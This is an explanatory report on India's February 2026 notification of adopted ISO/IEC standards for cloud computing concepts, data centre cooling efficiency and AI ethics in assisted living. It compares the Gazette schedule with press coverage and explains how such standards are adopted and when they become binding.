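# India's 2026 standards for cloud computing, data centre cooling and AI ethics

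## What India notified in February 2026

The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS), India's national standards body, works under the Department of Consumer Affairs. It publishes Indian Standards, which are technical documents with numbers beginning "IS" that BIS either drafts itself or adopts from other standards organisations. In February 2026 BIS announced 13 of them, all adopted from international bodies, in the Gazette of India, the government's official journal. They include a document on cloud computing concepts, a method for measuring the efficiency of data centre cooling, and a document on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) in active assisted living (AAL), technology that helps people, often older or disabled, to live independently.

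The Bureau of Indian Standards' (2026) Gazette notice supports much less than reports in early March claimed. It is a schedule of numbers, titles and dates with no technical text, and the titles are narrower than the reports' headlines. Indian Infrastructure's *India notifies standards for cloud computing, data centres and AI ethics* reported that the country had for the first time notified standards for cloud computing, data centre performance and the ethical use of AI. Dhyeya IAS's *India Notifies Cloud, Data Centre and AI Ethics Standards* (2026), a briefing for civil service candidates, said the standards also covered interoperability between cloud providers and the operational reliability of data centres.

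### How an international document becomes an Indian Standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards for most industries, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic technology. They issue many information technology standards jointly, under the label "ISO/IEC". Their members are national bodies such as the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS). BIS recorded in a July 2024 committee agenda that India is a participating member of the ISO/IEC subcommittees on cloud computing and on data centres, and must vote on every document they circulate. India therefore has a vote on texts that it may later adopt.

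Section 10 of the BIS Act 2016 allows the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) to establish its own standards or adopt those of other institutions, in India or abroad, according to the BIS handbook for committee members. An adoption is identical when BIS leaves the technical content unchanged. In its catalogues, BIS labels home-grown documents "Indigenous" and distinguishes two ways of numbering identical adoptions. Under single numbering, the document keeps its international number with "IS" in front, so ISO 11506:2017, on archiving electronic data, became IS/ISO 11506:2017. Under dual numbering, it also receives an Indian number.

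The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Program of Work* (2025) for LITD 31, its committee for cloud computing and data centres, labels every standard published by mid-December 2025 "Identical under single numbering". The cloud and cooling documents notified in February 2026 have numbers of the same form. An engineer who already owns the international edition of an identically adopted standard has the technical content of the Indian one.

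BIS's management has doubts about relying on adoption. Its August 2024 office order, *Guidelines for strengthening the Standardisation Ecosystem in the country* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), warns that too much adoption hinders original work and "fosters the tendency to take rather than make a standard". Since then, most adoptions have needed the Director General's prior approval, and the proposal must explain the document's relevance to India. The Gazette notice does not explain the relevance of any of the 13 documents.

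Under rule 15, as it appears in the Government of India's *Section 15 in Bureau of Indian Standards Rules, 2017* (2017), BIS must consult interested parties, such as consumers, regulators, industry and laboratories. The last step is notification in the Gazette, which is required to establish, revise or withdraw any standard. The February notice cites rule 15 of the 2018 Rules. Notification makes a document an Indian Standard but does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it.

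### Vocabulary, measurement, guidance and requirements

Much of the confusion in March came from the word "standard", which covers documents with quite different uses.

A vocabulary or concepts document defines terms, so that a hospital and a cloud company can sign a contract in which "public cloud" has one agreed meaning, without either having to change its systems. A measurement method specifies what to meter, at which point and over what period, so that figures from two operators are comparable. It does not set a passing value. Guidance gives designers considerations and recommendations to weigh, usually worded with "should". Requirements, usually worded with "shall", are conditions that a product or an organisation either meets or fails, and an auditor can pass or fail something only against requirements. These categories can overlap. For instance, a measurement method also contains "shall"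 sentences, but they govern how the measurement is done, not what the result must be.

The February documents on cloud computing, data centre cooling and AI ethics set out concepts, a measurement method and guidance, respectively. None of them sets a minimum quality of cloud service, a minimum cooling efficiency or a test that an AI system must pass. Readers in India have some reason to expect such requirements. Someone who knows the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) from its mark on a pressure cooker or a helmet will naturally read "standard for cloud computing" as a specification that cloud services must meet. According to the BIS handbook, 47 per cent of Indian Standards are product specifications, 21 per cent are test methods, 13 per cent are codes of practice and only 4 per cent are terminology.

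### The notice and its dates

BIS established the 13 standards on 18 February 2026. The notice, signed for BIS by Chitra Gupta, a deputy director general, is dated 20 February. It appears in issue No. 123 of the Gazette's "Extraordinary" series, dated 24 February. The file's electronic signature is dated 25 February, and the Gazette's identifier for the document, CG-DL-E-25022026-270453, includes that date. Press reports followed in early March.

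Most reporters dated the notification 25 February, presumably from the identifier or the signature. That is harmless in a news story, but in a contract or compliance file it is better to cite 18 February for the standards and 20 February for the notice.

Career Ahead's *India Introduces Cloud, Data Centre, and AI Ethics Standards* and its companion article, *India Sets New Standards for Cloud, Data Centers, and AI Ethics*, attributed the announcement to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. The notice is headed "Bureau of Indian Standards (Department of Consumer Affairs)" and does not mention the IT ministry. BIS has its own electronics and information technology department, the "LITD" in its committee names, which may explain the mistake. The error matters because the IT ministry leads India's AI policy, so a reader who believes it issued these documents will take them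 for a policy decision about AI. A later government account, reproduced in Indian Infrastructure's *Government promotes sustainable growth of data centres*, credits the data centre standards to BIS and its committee LITD 31.

The table lists the three entries that the reports covered. Its last column shows the numbers in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Weekly Standard Bulletin* (2026) for the third week of February, which differ in form and, in one case, in substance.

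| Number in the Gazette | Subject | Kind of document | Number in the BIS bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|
| IS/ISO/IEC 22123-2:2023 | Cloud computing, Part 2: Concepts | Concepts | IS/ISO/IEC 22123 (Part 2):2023 |
| IS/ISO/IEC 30134-7:2023 | Data centre key performance indicators, Part 7: Cooling efficiency ratio (CER) | Measurement method | IS/ISO/IEC 30134 (Part 7):2023 |
| IS/IEC SRD 63416:2023 | Ethical considerations of AI when applied in the AAL context | Guidance | IS 63416:2026 |

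The year at the end of each Gazette number is that of the international edition, so these are 2023 texts that India adopted in 2026.

The other ten entries did not make headlines. Three concern asset management, the care of physical and other assets over their lifetime. One of these covers aligning financial and non-financial functions, one covers public policy, and one covers people and competence. Three more entries are test methods for optical fibres, and another is a voltage test for coaxial cable. The remaining three are the USB4 specification and two documents on a reference architecture for assisted living, which is also the field of the AI ethics document.

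Five of those ten replace older editions, and BIS let both editions remain in force until 18 August 2026, when the old ones were due for withdrawal. The withdrawal columns read "NA" for the cloud, cooling and AI ethics documents, meaning that no earlier edition of the same document was due to be withdrawn. India may still have had other documents on these subjects.

The notice was also a small part of BIS's ordinary output. The bulletin lists 30 standards published on 18 February, made up of the 13 and another 17 on medical subjects, from spinal implants to the screw threads of spectacle frames. According to the April issue of the Bureau of Indian Standards' newsletter, *Manak Samachar* (2026), BIS published 312 new and 400 revised standards in March and had 22,962 in all. On 9 March the Bureau of Indian Standards (2026) issued another notice with the same wording. The number in brackets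 after its file reference was 1477, compared with 1436 in February. If BIS numbers these notices in sequence, it issued about forty in 17 days.

### The press account beside the schedule

The March summaries seem to draw on a report in Mint, an Indian business daily. *India's New Standards for Cloud, Data Centre, and Ethical AI*, another digest for examination candidates, published by Insights on India, gives its source as "LM", probably Live Mint, the paper's website. Career Ahead refers to "the Mint report". A shared source would explain why almost all the summaries repeat the same three phrases: common definitions for cloud systems, performance metrics for data centres, and ethics in the design of AI. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that any of the phrases is accurate.

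"Common definitions" is the closest description of the schedule. A document of cloud concepts does supply shared meanings, although the vocabulary itself is in Part 1 of the same series, which BIS had already adopted. Data exchange requires shared data formats and interfaces, and the only interface specification among the 13 standards is the one for USB. Two hospitals can agree on what a cloud service is and still store their records in formats that neither can read from the other. Insights on India expected standard terms to ensure "seamless data exchange" between platforms, with hospital records as the example. Devangshu Datta's column *Setting Standards* (2026) uses the same example.

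The notice adds only one metric, the cooling efficiency ratio, so the plural in "performance metrics" is wrong. The ratio is the heat removed from a data centre divided by the electrical energy that its cooling system uses. The summaries also mention power usage effectiveness (PUE), which compares a data centre's total energy use with that of its IT equipment, and the corresponding measures for water (WUE) and carbon (CUE). BIS had adopted all three earlier, so none of them is in the February schedule. Insights on India correctly wrote that India would "continue to use" them. Datta mistakenly credited BIS with "its own formal methodology" for cooling, when the method comes from ISO and IEC. Career Ahead made the largest error by reporting minimum PUE values, since the schedule contains no PUE standard. The description had improved by September. India Briefing's *Understanding India's BIS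 Framework for Data Centre Efficiency* (2026) presents the BIS data centre standards as common metrics for energy, water, carbon and cooling, which fits the whole collection but not the February addition alone.

The claim about "ethical deployment of AI" is the least accurate of the three because it omits the words that limit the document's scope. The full title ends "when applied in the Active Assisted Living (AAL) context". Without that limit, writers linked the document to whatever use of AI was in the news. Insights on India applied it to case summaries in the courts, and Datta added the filtering of job applications and decisions on loans, insurance and mortgages. Bias is a serious concern in these areas, and a document about assisted living may still offer useful ideas to someone drafting policy for them, but BIS did not adopt a document on AI in courts, hiring or lending that February.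 Career Ahead also said the ethics standard was based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard with auditable requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and listed duties such as impact assessments. ISO/IEC 42001 is a different document and is not in the schedule.

Other commentary said the notice set rules on disaster recovery, data localisation, vendor lock-in, edge computing and the labelling of AI-generated content. None of the 13 titles concerns any of these subjects. A text on cloud concepts may well discuss moving data between providers, but discussing data portability does not give customers a right to it.

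One claim seems to have become exaggerated as it was repeated. Insights on India wrote that "sovereign" AI models, meaning models developed under national control, had "already challenged" cloud definitions notified "just months ago", though the February standards were only a few weeks old. Datta's column said the same models "recently forced an update" of the definitions. The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) was revising its cloud vocabulary, but it says the draft had already been through public comment by December 2025, so models that appeared in early 2026 cannot have prompted the revision.

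The reports were mostly right about the standards' origin and legal status. They correctly traced the standards to ISO and IEC, and they described them as voluntary unless the government issues a quality control order, which makes conformity compulsory. The claim that these were India's first such standards is wrong at least for cloud computing and data centres, where LITD 31 already had 14 standards.

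### Checking a Gazette notice

Anyone can check this comparison by using the identifier quoted above to find the February notice on the Gazette's public website. The Hindi text comes first, and the English begins on the fourth page. The issuer's name appears above the word "Notification", and the opening sentence names the rule under which it acted. The titles in the schedule are worth reading in full, because the limits of a standard's subject often come at the end. The third column gives the date of establishment, and the fourth and fifth show which older edition BIS will withdraw and when. The English schedule repeats the cloud entry at the top of its last page, so a count of the rows gives 14, one too many.

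The next place to look is the "Know Your Standards" search on the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) website. For example, the record for *Guide for Drafting and Presentation of Indian Standards* (2019), the BIS guide to adopting international standards, has fields for the degree of equivalence (whether the adoption is identical), the responsible committee, the number of amendments and the related Gazette document. The "Aspect" field, which sorts standards into products, test methods and so on, is less reliable. In the LITD 31 programme, BIS files the general overview of data centre indicators under product standards.

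Searches work best with the bare number, such as 63416, because BIS writes the prefixes and years inconsistently. The bulletin lists the AI ethics document as "IS 63416:2026", which makes it look like a new text written in India. It lists the first part of the assisted living architecture as "IS 63240 (Part 1):2026", although the Gazette has IS/IEC 63240-1:2024, and it omits the "IS" from the coaxial cable test. Where the two disagree, the Gazette number is the one to cite, because the Gazette notice formally establishes the standard and its number makes the international original easy to find.

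## Which related Indian standards came before and after

None of the three February documents was India's first standard in its field. The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) published a cloud vocabulary in July 2022, had adopted the international method for calculating PUE by March 2023, and published a general document on AI ethics in May 2023. The table lists the main documents in order. The months for the earlier cloud and data centre standards come from a BIS committee agenda, *11th Meeting of Cloud Computing, IT & Data Centres, LITD 31* (2024).

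| Published or established | Indian Standard | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 (since withdrawn) | IS 11713, Parts 1 to 4 | Planning of computer complexes |
| July 2022 | IS/ISO/IEC 17788:2014 | Cloud overview and vocabulary |
| August 2022 | IS/ISO/IEC 22123-1:2021 | Cloud vocabulary |
| August 2022 | IS/ISO/IEC 19944-1:2020 | Data flows in cloud services |
| By March 2023 | IS/ISO/IEC 30134, Parts 1 to 5 | Data centre indicators, including PUE |
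| May 2023 | IS/ISO/IEC TR 24368:2022 | Ethical and societal concerns about AI |
| December 2023 | IS/ISO/IEC 30134, Parts 6, 8 and 9 | Energy reuse, CUE and WUE |
| December 2023 | IS/ISO/IEC 22237, Parts 1, 3 and 4 | Data centre concepts, power and environmental control |
| By June 2025 | IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | AI management system |
| 18 February 2026 | The three documents in the press reports | Cloud concepts, cooling, AI in assisted living |
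| 27 February 2026 | IS/ISO/IEC 22123-3:2023 | Cloud reference architecture |
| 6 March 2026 | IS/ISO/IEC TR 10822-1:2025 | Managing several clouds |
| 6 March 2026 | IS/ISO/IEC 22237, Parts 2 and 6 | Data centre buildings and security systems |
| June 2026 | IS/ISO/IEC 27018:2025 | Personal data in public clouds |

### The earlier standards

The Bureau of Indian Standards listed 14 standards for LITD 31 on 18 December 2025. Three concern cloud computing, three concern data centre facilities and eight are data centre performance indicators. Two of the cloud standards are vocabularies, so India already had "common definitions" for cloud computing before 2026.

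BIS once wrote its own documents in this area. Its 1986 guides covered the layout, safety, security and services of what were then called computer complexes. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *10th Meeting of Cloud Computing, IT & Data Centres LITD 31* (2024), the minutes of a July 2024 meeting, records that the council above the committee had recently approved the guides' withdrawal.

The evidence is less clear for AI ethics. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Compendium on Standardization for Artificial Intelligence*, from June 2025, has 18 entries for published standards, and all but one carry the prefix "IS". The exception is ISO/IEC TR 24368, the general overview of ethical and societal concerns, so a reader could reasonably conclude that India had never adopted it.

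India had already adopted ISO/IEC TR 24368:2022. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Overview of Ethical and Societal Concerns* (2023) has the number IS/ISO/IEC TR 24368:2022 on its cover, and its national foreword confirms that the adoption is identical. The Bureau's catalogue, *Know your standards*, also has a record for it, with a Gazette document attached. The compendium omits the "IS", which looks like a slip. This earlier document covers AI in general, so it matches the March headlines better than the assisted living document that prompted them.

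Mint, the newspaper behind most of the March summaries, had covered Indian AI standards three months earlier. On 10 December, Kumar (2025) reported in *New BIS norms for AI, finance, infra* that BIS had notified 12 standards in one round. The article gave the AI standards the most prominence.

### The sense in which "first" is true

The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) had not adopted these three texts before. Its bulletin for that week lists all three as new rather than revised standards, and the December 2024 agenda marks the cloud concepts and cooling documents as not yet adopted.

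The claim to be first is strongest for cooling. The international series on data centre indicators had nine parts, and India had already adopted all of them except Part 7, which covers the cooling efficiency ratio. The parts it adopted earlier cover matters such as total energy, servers, carbon and water, and none measures the cooling system's performance separately. Part 7 can therefore fairly be called India's first standard indicator for data centre cooling efficiency.

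The AI document seems to be the first Indian Standard on the ethics of AI in one particular setting, which is much narrower than being the first on ethical AI. The cloud computing standard has little claim to being first, since it is Part 2 of a series and extends a subject that Part 1 introduced.

### From international text to Indian Standard

BIS runs a "mirror committee" for each international committee that it follows closely. Its members comment on that committee's drafts, decide how India votes and later choose which finished texts India should adopt. LITD 31 mirrors two ISO/IEC subcommittees, SC 38 on cloud computing and SC 39 on data centres, and LITD 30 mirrors SC 42 on AI. The cloud concepts document followed this usual route.

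1. Experts in an ISO/IEC working group write the first drafts. Later drafts go to the member countries, which reply through their mirror committees, as a Bureau of Indian Standards paper for LITD 30 explains. ISO and IEC published the cloud concepts text in 2023.
2. The Indian committee chooses what to adopt. In July 2024 LITD 31 told its two panels, one for data centres and one for cloud computing, to review the published international standards and recommend candidates.
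3. BIS puts a draft into "wide circulation", which means publishing it for anyone to comment on. The draft consists of the international text and a short national foreword. BIS numbered the concepts draft 27452. The drafts on either side of it, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Cloud Computing — Concepts for Multi Cloud* (2025) and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Cloud Computing — Part 3* (2025), both date from March 2025 and gave readers until 25 May to comment. The concepts draft very probably had the same timetable.
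4. The committee deals with the comments and finalises the text. By 18 December 2025 the concepts draft was one of six on LITD 31's list that had completed wide circulation.
5. The Electronics and Information Technology Division Council, which sits above the committees in this field, approves the adoption. The foreword to the 2023 AI ethics document records this step.
6. BIS prints the standard, establishes it and notifies it in the Gazette, in this case in February 2026.

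The Indian stages, from circulation to establishment, took about eleven months. The text was already more than a year old when they began.

The cooling document does not appear at any stage of drafting on the December 2025 list, although BIS established it two months later. The three cloud and data centre standards that BIS established on 6 March are also missing from the list. BIS has moved standards published after 1 October 2025 to a new portal and may have been tracking its newer drafts there, so their absence from the list does not show that it skipped consultation.

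The AI ethics document probably came from a different committee. Garg (2024), in a set of Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) slides, lists Active Assisted Living as LITD 35, separate from AI. The document is also missing from the list of 32 published standards that BIS gave in May 2026 for LITD 30, the Artificial Intelligence committee.

### Who sits on the committees

G. Siva Kumar of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay chaired LITD 31 in 2024. Its members included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and the Indian hosting company ESDS. The government members were the IT ministry, the National Informatics Centre and C-DAC, a computing research centre. The other members included universities, the Cloud Security Alliance, the Clearing Corporation of India, UNICEF's Delhi office and three people serving in a personal capacity. The membership list includes no hospital or consumer association,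 though hospitals were the most common example in the March commentary.

In July 2024 the committee decided to ask four organisations for new nominees because they had missed the previous two meetings. Two of the four were government bodies, the National Informatics Centre and the IT ministry's testing and certification arm.

Large cloud companies were directly involved in assessing the data centre standards. At the Bureau of Indian Standards' *6th Meeting of Cloud Computing, IT & Data Centres LITD 31* (2023), members approved a batch of documents for publication and set up a panel to study how the standards might affect existing data centres. The panel included Amazon, Oracle and ESDS, along with C-DAC, an industry council and an independent expert. It makes sense to ask operators whether they can carry out a measurement, but they have an obvious interest in the answer.

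The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) set up the committee LITD 30 in 2018. Its members include several leading technical institutes, the technology companies TCS and Infosys, the industry bodies NASSCOM and CII, the IT ministry, and the government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog. In May 2024 the committee decided to finalise the adoption of ISO/IEC 42001, according to BIS minutes. Pushpak Bhattacharyya chaired its September 2024 meeting, according to separate minutes (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024).

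### What BIS added after February

Nine days after the February documents, BIS established Part 3 of the cloud series, a reference architecture, and notified it on 2 March (Bureau of Indian Standards file number 1458). The vocabulary, concepts and architecture were then all Indian Standards, but the press coverage that began that week left out the architecture.

The Bureau of Indian Standards (2026) notice of 9 March lists ten standards established on 6 March. Most cover other subjects, such as smart cards and QR codes. Three are relevant to this report, and none of them replaced an earlier Indian edition.

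The first is an overview of multi-cloud management, the work of running services from several cloud providers at once. ISO/IEC's *Cloud computing — Multi-cloud management — Part 1* (2025) is a technical report that describes the difficulties, the management activities and some use cases, and sets no requirements. India adopted it within ten months of its publication, much faster than it adopted the concepts document. The report had an Indian project leader, Bijoyendra Roychowdhuri, who sits on LITD 31. Insights on India had praised the February notification as a step towards India becoming a "standard-setter in tech", but the multi-cloud report, which it did not mention, is better evidence for that.

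The other two are parts of the series on data centre facilities, one on building construction and the other on security systems. LITD 31 sent an older version of the construction part to its impact panel in July 2023, more than two and a half years before the new version appeared in the Gazette.

These additions are closer than the February ones to what the IT ministry had asked for. In the December 2024 agenda, the ministry gave high priority to two subjects in LITD 31's field: minimum requirements for data centre infrastructure, and interoperability and portability between clouds. BIS was already paying for research on both, at the National Institute of Technology in Jalandhar and at Vel Tech Multi Tech in Chennai. For interoperability and portability, the ministry named the international standard ISO/IEC 19941, but it is not in the February or 9 March schedules, and an overview of multi-cloud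 management is a weak substitute for it.

In June the Bureau of Indian Standards (2026) notified a new edition of IS/ISO/IEC 27018, on protecting personal data in public clouds, to replace one based on the 2019 international text. The December 2024 agenda assigns this subject to LITD 17, so LITD 31's list of 14 does not cover all of India's cloud standards. But according to the same agenda, no Indian Standard on the subject existed. Either that entry was wrong or BIS adopted the 2019 text later.

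The AI list has also grown. By 25 May 2026 it included a report on bias in AI systems and a five-part series on data quality, which the compendium had described as under development a year earlier. The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) had circulated the draft bias report, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Bias in AI systems* (2025), for comment until 30 November 2025. Standards on AI impact assessment and on the bodies that audit AI management systems have draft numbers close to that of the bias report, so BIS probably processed them together.

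### Finding the edition in force

The BIS catalogue is now split between the old search page and the new portal, which holds all the 2026 documents discussed here. The catalogue's subject categories are no help in finding related standards, because the old page lists the 2023 AI ethics document under "Batteries and cells".

BIS's weekly bulletin lists new standards, revisions, amendments and withdrawals separately. Its monthly newsletter names some of the drafts open for comment and links to the full list.

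The committee lists are useful for finding titles but unreliable on status. LITD 31's December 2025 list has 14 entries but gives the total as eight published standards. LITD 30's May 2026 list shows ISO/IEC 42001 both as published and as a draft still at the printer. The adoption table in the December 2024 agenda is even less reliable, because it marks as adopted ten cloud documents that are absent from the committee's own list of published standards, including a three-part framework for service level agreements. It would be unsafe to cite any of these ten as an Indian Standard without finding its Gazette notice.

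ISO and IEC had not replaced the 2023 text of their cloud series when Switzerland issued its own 2026 editions. SNV, the Swiss standards body, lists all three parts as current with that text. India's Parts 2 and 3 match it, but its vocabulary, Part 1, was an edition behind in December 2025, when the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) still listed the 2021 version as published. The replacement draft, BIS's *Information Technology — Cloud Computing Part 1* (2025), had been open for comment until 24 October. Anyone using the new concepts document should check whether that revision has appeared, because they may otherwise be reading 2023 concepts with 2021 definitions.

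PUE is the more serious case, because people put PUE figures in contracts. India's standard follows the 2016 edition. iTeh Standards' *January 2026* (2026) reports that ISO and IEC issued a new edition that month, just before the February notification. BIS had notice of the change, since a draft of it was on LITD 31's list for voting in December 2024. A revision of the WUE standard was also under way by then.

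A contract should therefore give the year as well as the number. According to the foreword to the 2023 AI ethics document, a dated reference inside a standard refers only to that edition, while an undated reference refers to the latest edition, including any amendments. Under that convention, "ISO/IEC 30134-2" now means the 2026 method, while "IS/ISO/IEC 30134-2:2016" means the older one.

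## When an Indian Standard is binding and what conformity can be claimed

Indian Standards are voluntary unless a contract stipulates them, legislation refers to them or a specific government order makes them mandatory (Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food and Public Distribution, *The Bureau of Indian Standards Rules, 2018*, rule 24). The February notice from the Bureau of Indian Standards contains no such order.

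To find out whether a standard is binding, a firm should check first for an order, then for another law, and then its own contracts. Orders come first because breaching one carries the heaviest penalties.

### Is there a government order?

A quality control order (QCO) binds everyone who makes or sells the products it covers. Section 16 of *The Bureau of Indian Standards Act, 2016* lets the central government issue one, after consulting the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS), in the public interest, to protect health, the environment or national security, or to prevent unfair trade practices. According to the BIS *Guidance Document on Quality Control Orders (QCOs)*, the ministry responsible for the product issues the order and BIS grants the licences. From the order's start date, nobody may make, import, sell, lease or store the product without a BIS licence and the Standard Mark, which shows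 conformity to a standard. Some orders accept a certificate of conformity instead. A foreign factory that exports the product to India therefore needs its own licence or certificate.

An order makes compulsory only the standards it names. An order on the power supplies inside a data centre, for example, would not make the method for measuring cooling efficiency compulsory. BIS lists the orders on its website under "Products under Compulsory Certification". An order applies the latest version of a standard from a date that BIS sets, usually after a period in which both the old and new versions count. The year in a standard's number therefore matters less in an order than in a contract.

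Violating an order can bring up to two years in prison, a fine, or both. The minimum fine is 2 lakh (200,000) rupees for a first offence and 5 lakh for later ones, and the maximum is ten times the value of the goods. If that value can't be determined, the previous year's turnover is used instead. The managers in charge at the time are liable along with the company. Parliament softened the penalties in dozens of laws in 2026, but TaxGuru's *Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Act, 2026* does not list the BIS Act among them.

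Section 16 covers processes, systems and services as well as goods, so the government could in principle issue an order on cloud hosting. There is no sign that it has ever issued one on any service. Guidance from the Bureau of Indian Standards consistently describes the orders as covering products, and the compulsory items in the bureau's *Scheme* include cement, light switches, clinical thermometers and steel wire for umbrella ribs. The list is not conclusive, since it belongs to a product scheme and would be unlikely to include a service. Still, the system of orders does seem to have been designed for goods, because the Act calculates fines from the value of "goods or articles" and it is unclear where a hosting company would put a mark.

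### Does another law or a contract require it?

Section 41 of the BIS Act leaves other laws on quality control in force, and some of them make Indian Standards compulsory without a quality control order. The Bureau of Indian Standards list cites a 1992 Act on infant foods for feeding bottles, and rules under the Explosives Act of 1884 for gas cylinders. A search for quality control orders alone would miss both. The list also marks milk powder, infant milk substitutes and packaged drinking water as "de-notified" from compulsory certification, so a standard can lose its legal force without any change to its text.

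Rule 24 makes a standard binding if legislation refers to it, which is very broad if taken literally. The sensible reading is that the standard binds only to the extent of the reference, so its effect depends on how the legislation is worded. If a future law on health records defined "public cloud" by referring to the cloud concepts document, hospitals would have to accept that definition for the purposes of that law, but nothing else in the document would bind them. Businesses with their own regulator, such as banks, should also check that regulator's directions.

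The February documents are most likely to become binding through a contract. A buyer can write a standard into a tender, and the winning bidder then has to follow it. The obligation binds only the parties, and a breach leads to the remedies in the contract, not the prison terms in section 29.

A contract clause that cites a standard has to give the supplier something to do. "The supplier shall comply with IS/ISO/IEC 22123-2:2023" is close to meaningless, because that document explains concepts. A workable clause would state that the contract uses cloud terms as the standard explains them. For cooling, a buyer could require the supplier to report the cooling efficiency ratio (CER) every quarter, measured by the method in IS/ISO/IEC 30134-7:2023. A state government could attach a similar condition to a subsidy under its data centre policy.

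If no order, law or contract requires the standard, it is voluntary, and a firm may use all of it, part of it or none.

### What the government could compel

Making the standards binding by order would work badly for at least two of these three documents, though it would work for a product such as a pressure cooker. The March reports described the standards as voluntary for now, which suggests that an order would be enough.

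An order under section 16 directs that a product or service "shall conform to a standard" and carry the Standard Mark. Every cloud service would conform to a document that only defines concepts, so the mark would give buyers no information. Lawmakers can still borrow the document's definitions.

The AI ethics document contains more that could influence a product, but it is guidance. Two design teams could consider the same recommendation about privacy in the home, reach opposite decisions about a bedroom camera, and both still follow the guidance. Before the government could enforce the document, someone would have to turn its considerations into conditions an inspector can check.

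Under Section 16, the government may notify "essential requirements", which are parameters that a product or service must achieve, instead of pointing to a whole standard. For a fall detector, it might set the longest acceptable delay before an alert reaches a carer. However, the Act ties essential requirements to health, safety and the environment. A limit on alert delay fits easily, but requirements for fairness between users, or for an explanation of why the system raised an alarm, would be harder to fit unless the government could show a link to safety.

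The cooling standard is the best candidate to become mandatory because it gives operators a method for measuring their CER. The government could require large data centres to report it by this method and decide separately whether to set a minimum value. A reporting rule would have to specify which sites report, how often, to whom, and who checks the meters. It would fit better in an energy law or a licence condition than in a QCO, whose main purpose is to keep unmarked products off the market.

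### The retreat from quality control orders

The government has been cutting back on QCOs, so any proposal for a new one would come at a bad time. Business Standard's *Unconditional reforms* (2026), an August editorial, reported that the number of QCOs rose from 70 in 2016 to 790 in 2025, based on an assessment attributed to NITI Aayog. Nearly 70 per cent of the orders covered raw materials, intermediate goods or capital goods, so much of the burden fell on Indian factories buying supplies.

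The 790 are probably products or standards rather than separate legal orders. BIS's list groups more than 130 steel standards under a single steel order, which the government has amended and replaced several times.

In October 2025 NITI Aayog recommended rolling back 208 QCOs. The government withdrew 69 in November, 55 on steel and 14 on chemicals, polymers and fibre materials for textiles. Business Standard attributed the decision partly to that advice and partly to trade tensions with the United States.

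In June 2026 the government loosened some of the remaining orders without withdrawing them. IANS's *DPIIT notifies quality control order to bolster supply chains, facilitate industry compliance* (2026) describes a transition order from the industry department that lets approved firms buy from manufacturers licensed under BIS's Scheme II, which relies on self-declaration. Previously, these firms had to buy from holders of a Scheme I licence, which involves factory inspection. The order lasts five years and covers toys, some footwear, washing machines, furniture and a few other goods. A committee of officials must first assess the risk, a condition the editorial considered enough to spoil the concession.

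Commerce minister Piyush Goyal went further in Tokyo on 25 August. He promised a framework to exempt equipment and components that semiconductor and AI companies need for factories in India, according to IANS's *India to ease BIS certification rules for high-tech firms* (2026). The exemptions might apply in bulk, or to a single product, project or company. They concern imported machinery, not the ethics of AI systems, but they suggest that the government is unlikely to choose a QCO as its next tool for cloud or AI companies.

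### Should these standards be compulsory?

Supporters of compulsory standards point out that a hospital cannot inspect its cloud provider's data centre, and that an elderly person's family cannot examine the model inside a monitoring device. If standards are optional, the firms that adopt them may well be the careful ones that needed them least. A compulsory standard would set the same minimum for everyone and might make the public more willing to trust AI.

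Making a standard compulsory would also give consumers some remedies that they have under a voluntary standard only if the seller chooses to take out a licence. Under section 18 of the BIS Act, if marked goods or services fall short of the standard, BIS can order the licence holder to stop supplying them and recall goods already sold. BIS must also direct the holder to repair or replace what it sold, or compensate the consumer.

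These are good arguments for compulsory requirements, but much weaker ones for making these three documents compulsory, because a minimum requirement has to set a level and none of the documents does. A government mark for "ethical AI" based on guidance could even do harm, because families would trust it more than the evidence justified.

The main objection to mandatory certification is its cost. The Global Trade Research Initiative (GTRI), an Indian think tank, argued in Business Standard's *GTRI calls for review of quality control orders to ease trade barriers* (2026) that mandatory certification raises prices and hurts small firms. In a survey by Japan's trade promotion agency that GTRI cited, 71.9 per cent of the Japanese manufacturers operating in India reported an effect from BIS certification or expected one. However, the effect could be anything from extra paperwork to a halted production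 line, and the respondents were manufacturers rather than software or hosting companies. A fixed licensing cost would probably burden a start-up more than it would Amazon.

Supporters can reply that much of this cost comes from inspections and licences, and that a reporting duty limited to large data centres would spare start-ups. That seems right for cooling, where an operator of any size ought to know how much electricity its chillers use. It is less convincing for AI, because a size threshold would exempt a small company that sells a product with serious risks.

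GTRI also warned that if other countries copied India's orders, Indian exporters would need a separate certificate for each market, even for products that already met international standards. Adopting ISO and IEC texts unchanged would not solve this problem, because the exporter would still pay for each country's inspection and licence.

The other objection is that certification can be too slow for fast-changing technology. Open Magazine's *The BIS Bottleneck* (2026) pointed out that semiconductor tools and precision machinery change quickly, sell in small numbers and can take months to certify. Cloud services and AI models change even faster. BIS has ways to adjust. It must review every standard at least once every five years, and it can issue a provisional standard for new technology, valid for up to two years and extendable by two more. But rule 27 bars the use of provisional standards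 for the Standard Mark, so the Rules already treat unsettled technology as a poor basis for certification. India's edition of the method for power usage effectiveness fell behind the international edition while it was still voluntary. The lag would have mattered more if the law had required operators to use it.

On balance, it is reasonable to require large sites to report cooling figures, but the case for making the other two documents mandatory in their current form is weak.

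### What a company may claim

Under section 17(2) of the BIS Act, nobody may publicly claim that a product, process, system or service conforms to an Indian Standard unless they have a valid certificate or licence from BIS or another authority approved by the central government. This applies to claims in advertisements, leaflets, price lists "or the like". The ban covers voluntary standards as well as compulsory ones, so a company may follow a voluntary standard without certification but may not advertise that it does. The penalties are the same as for breaking a QCO, including the prison term. Under Rule 34, BIS may also inspect where someone claims conformity, even if no law requires conformity.

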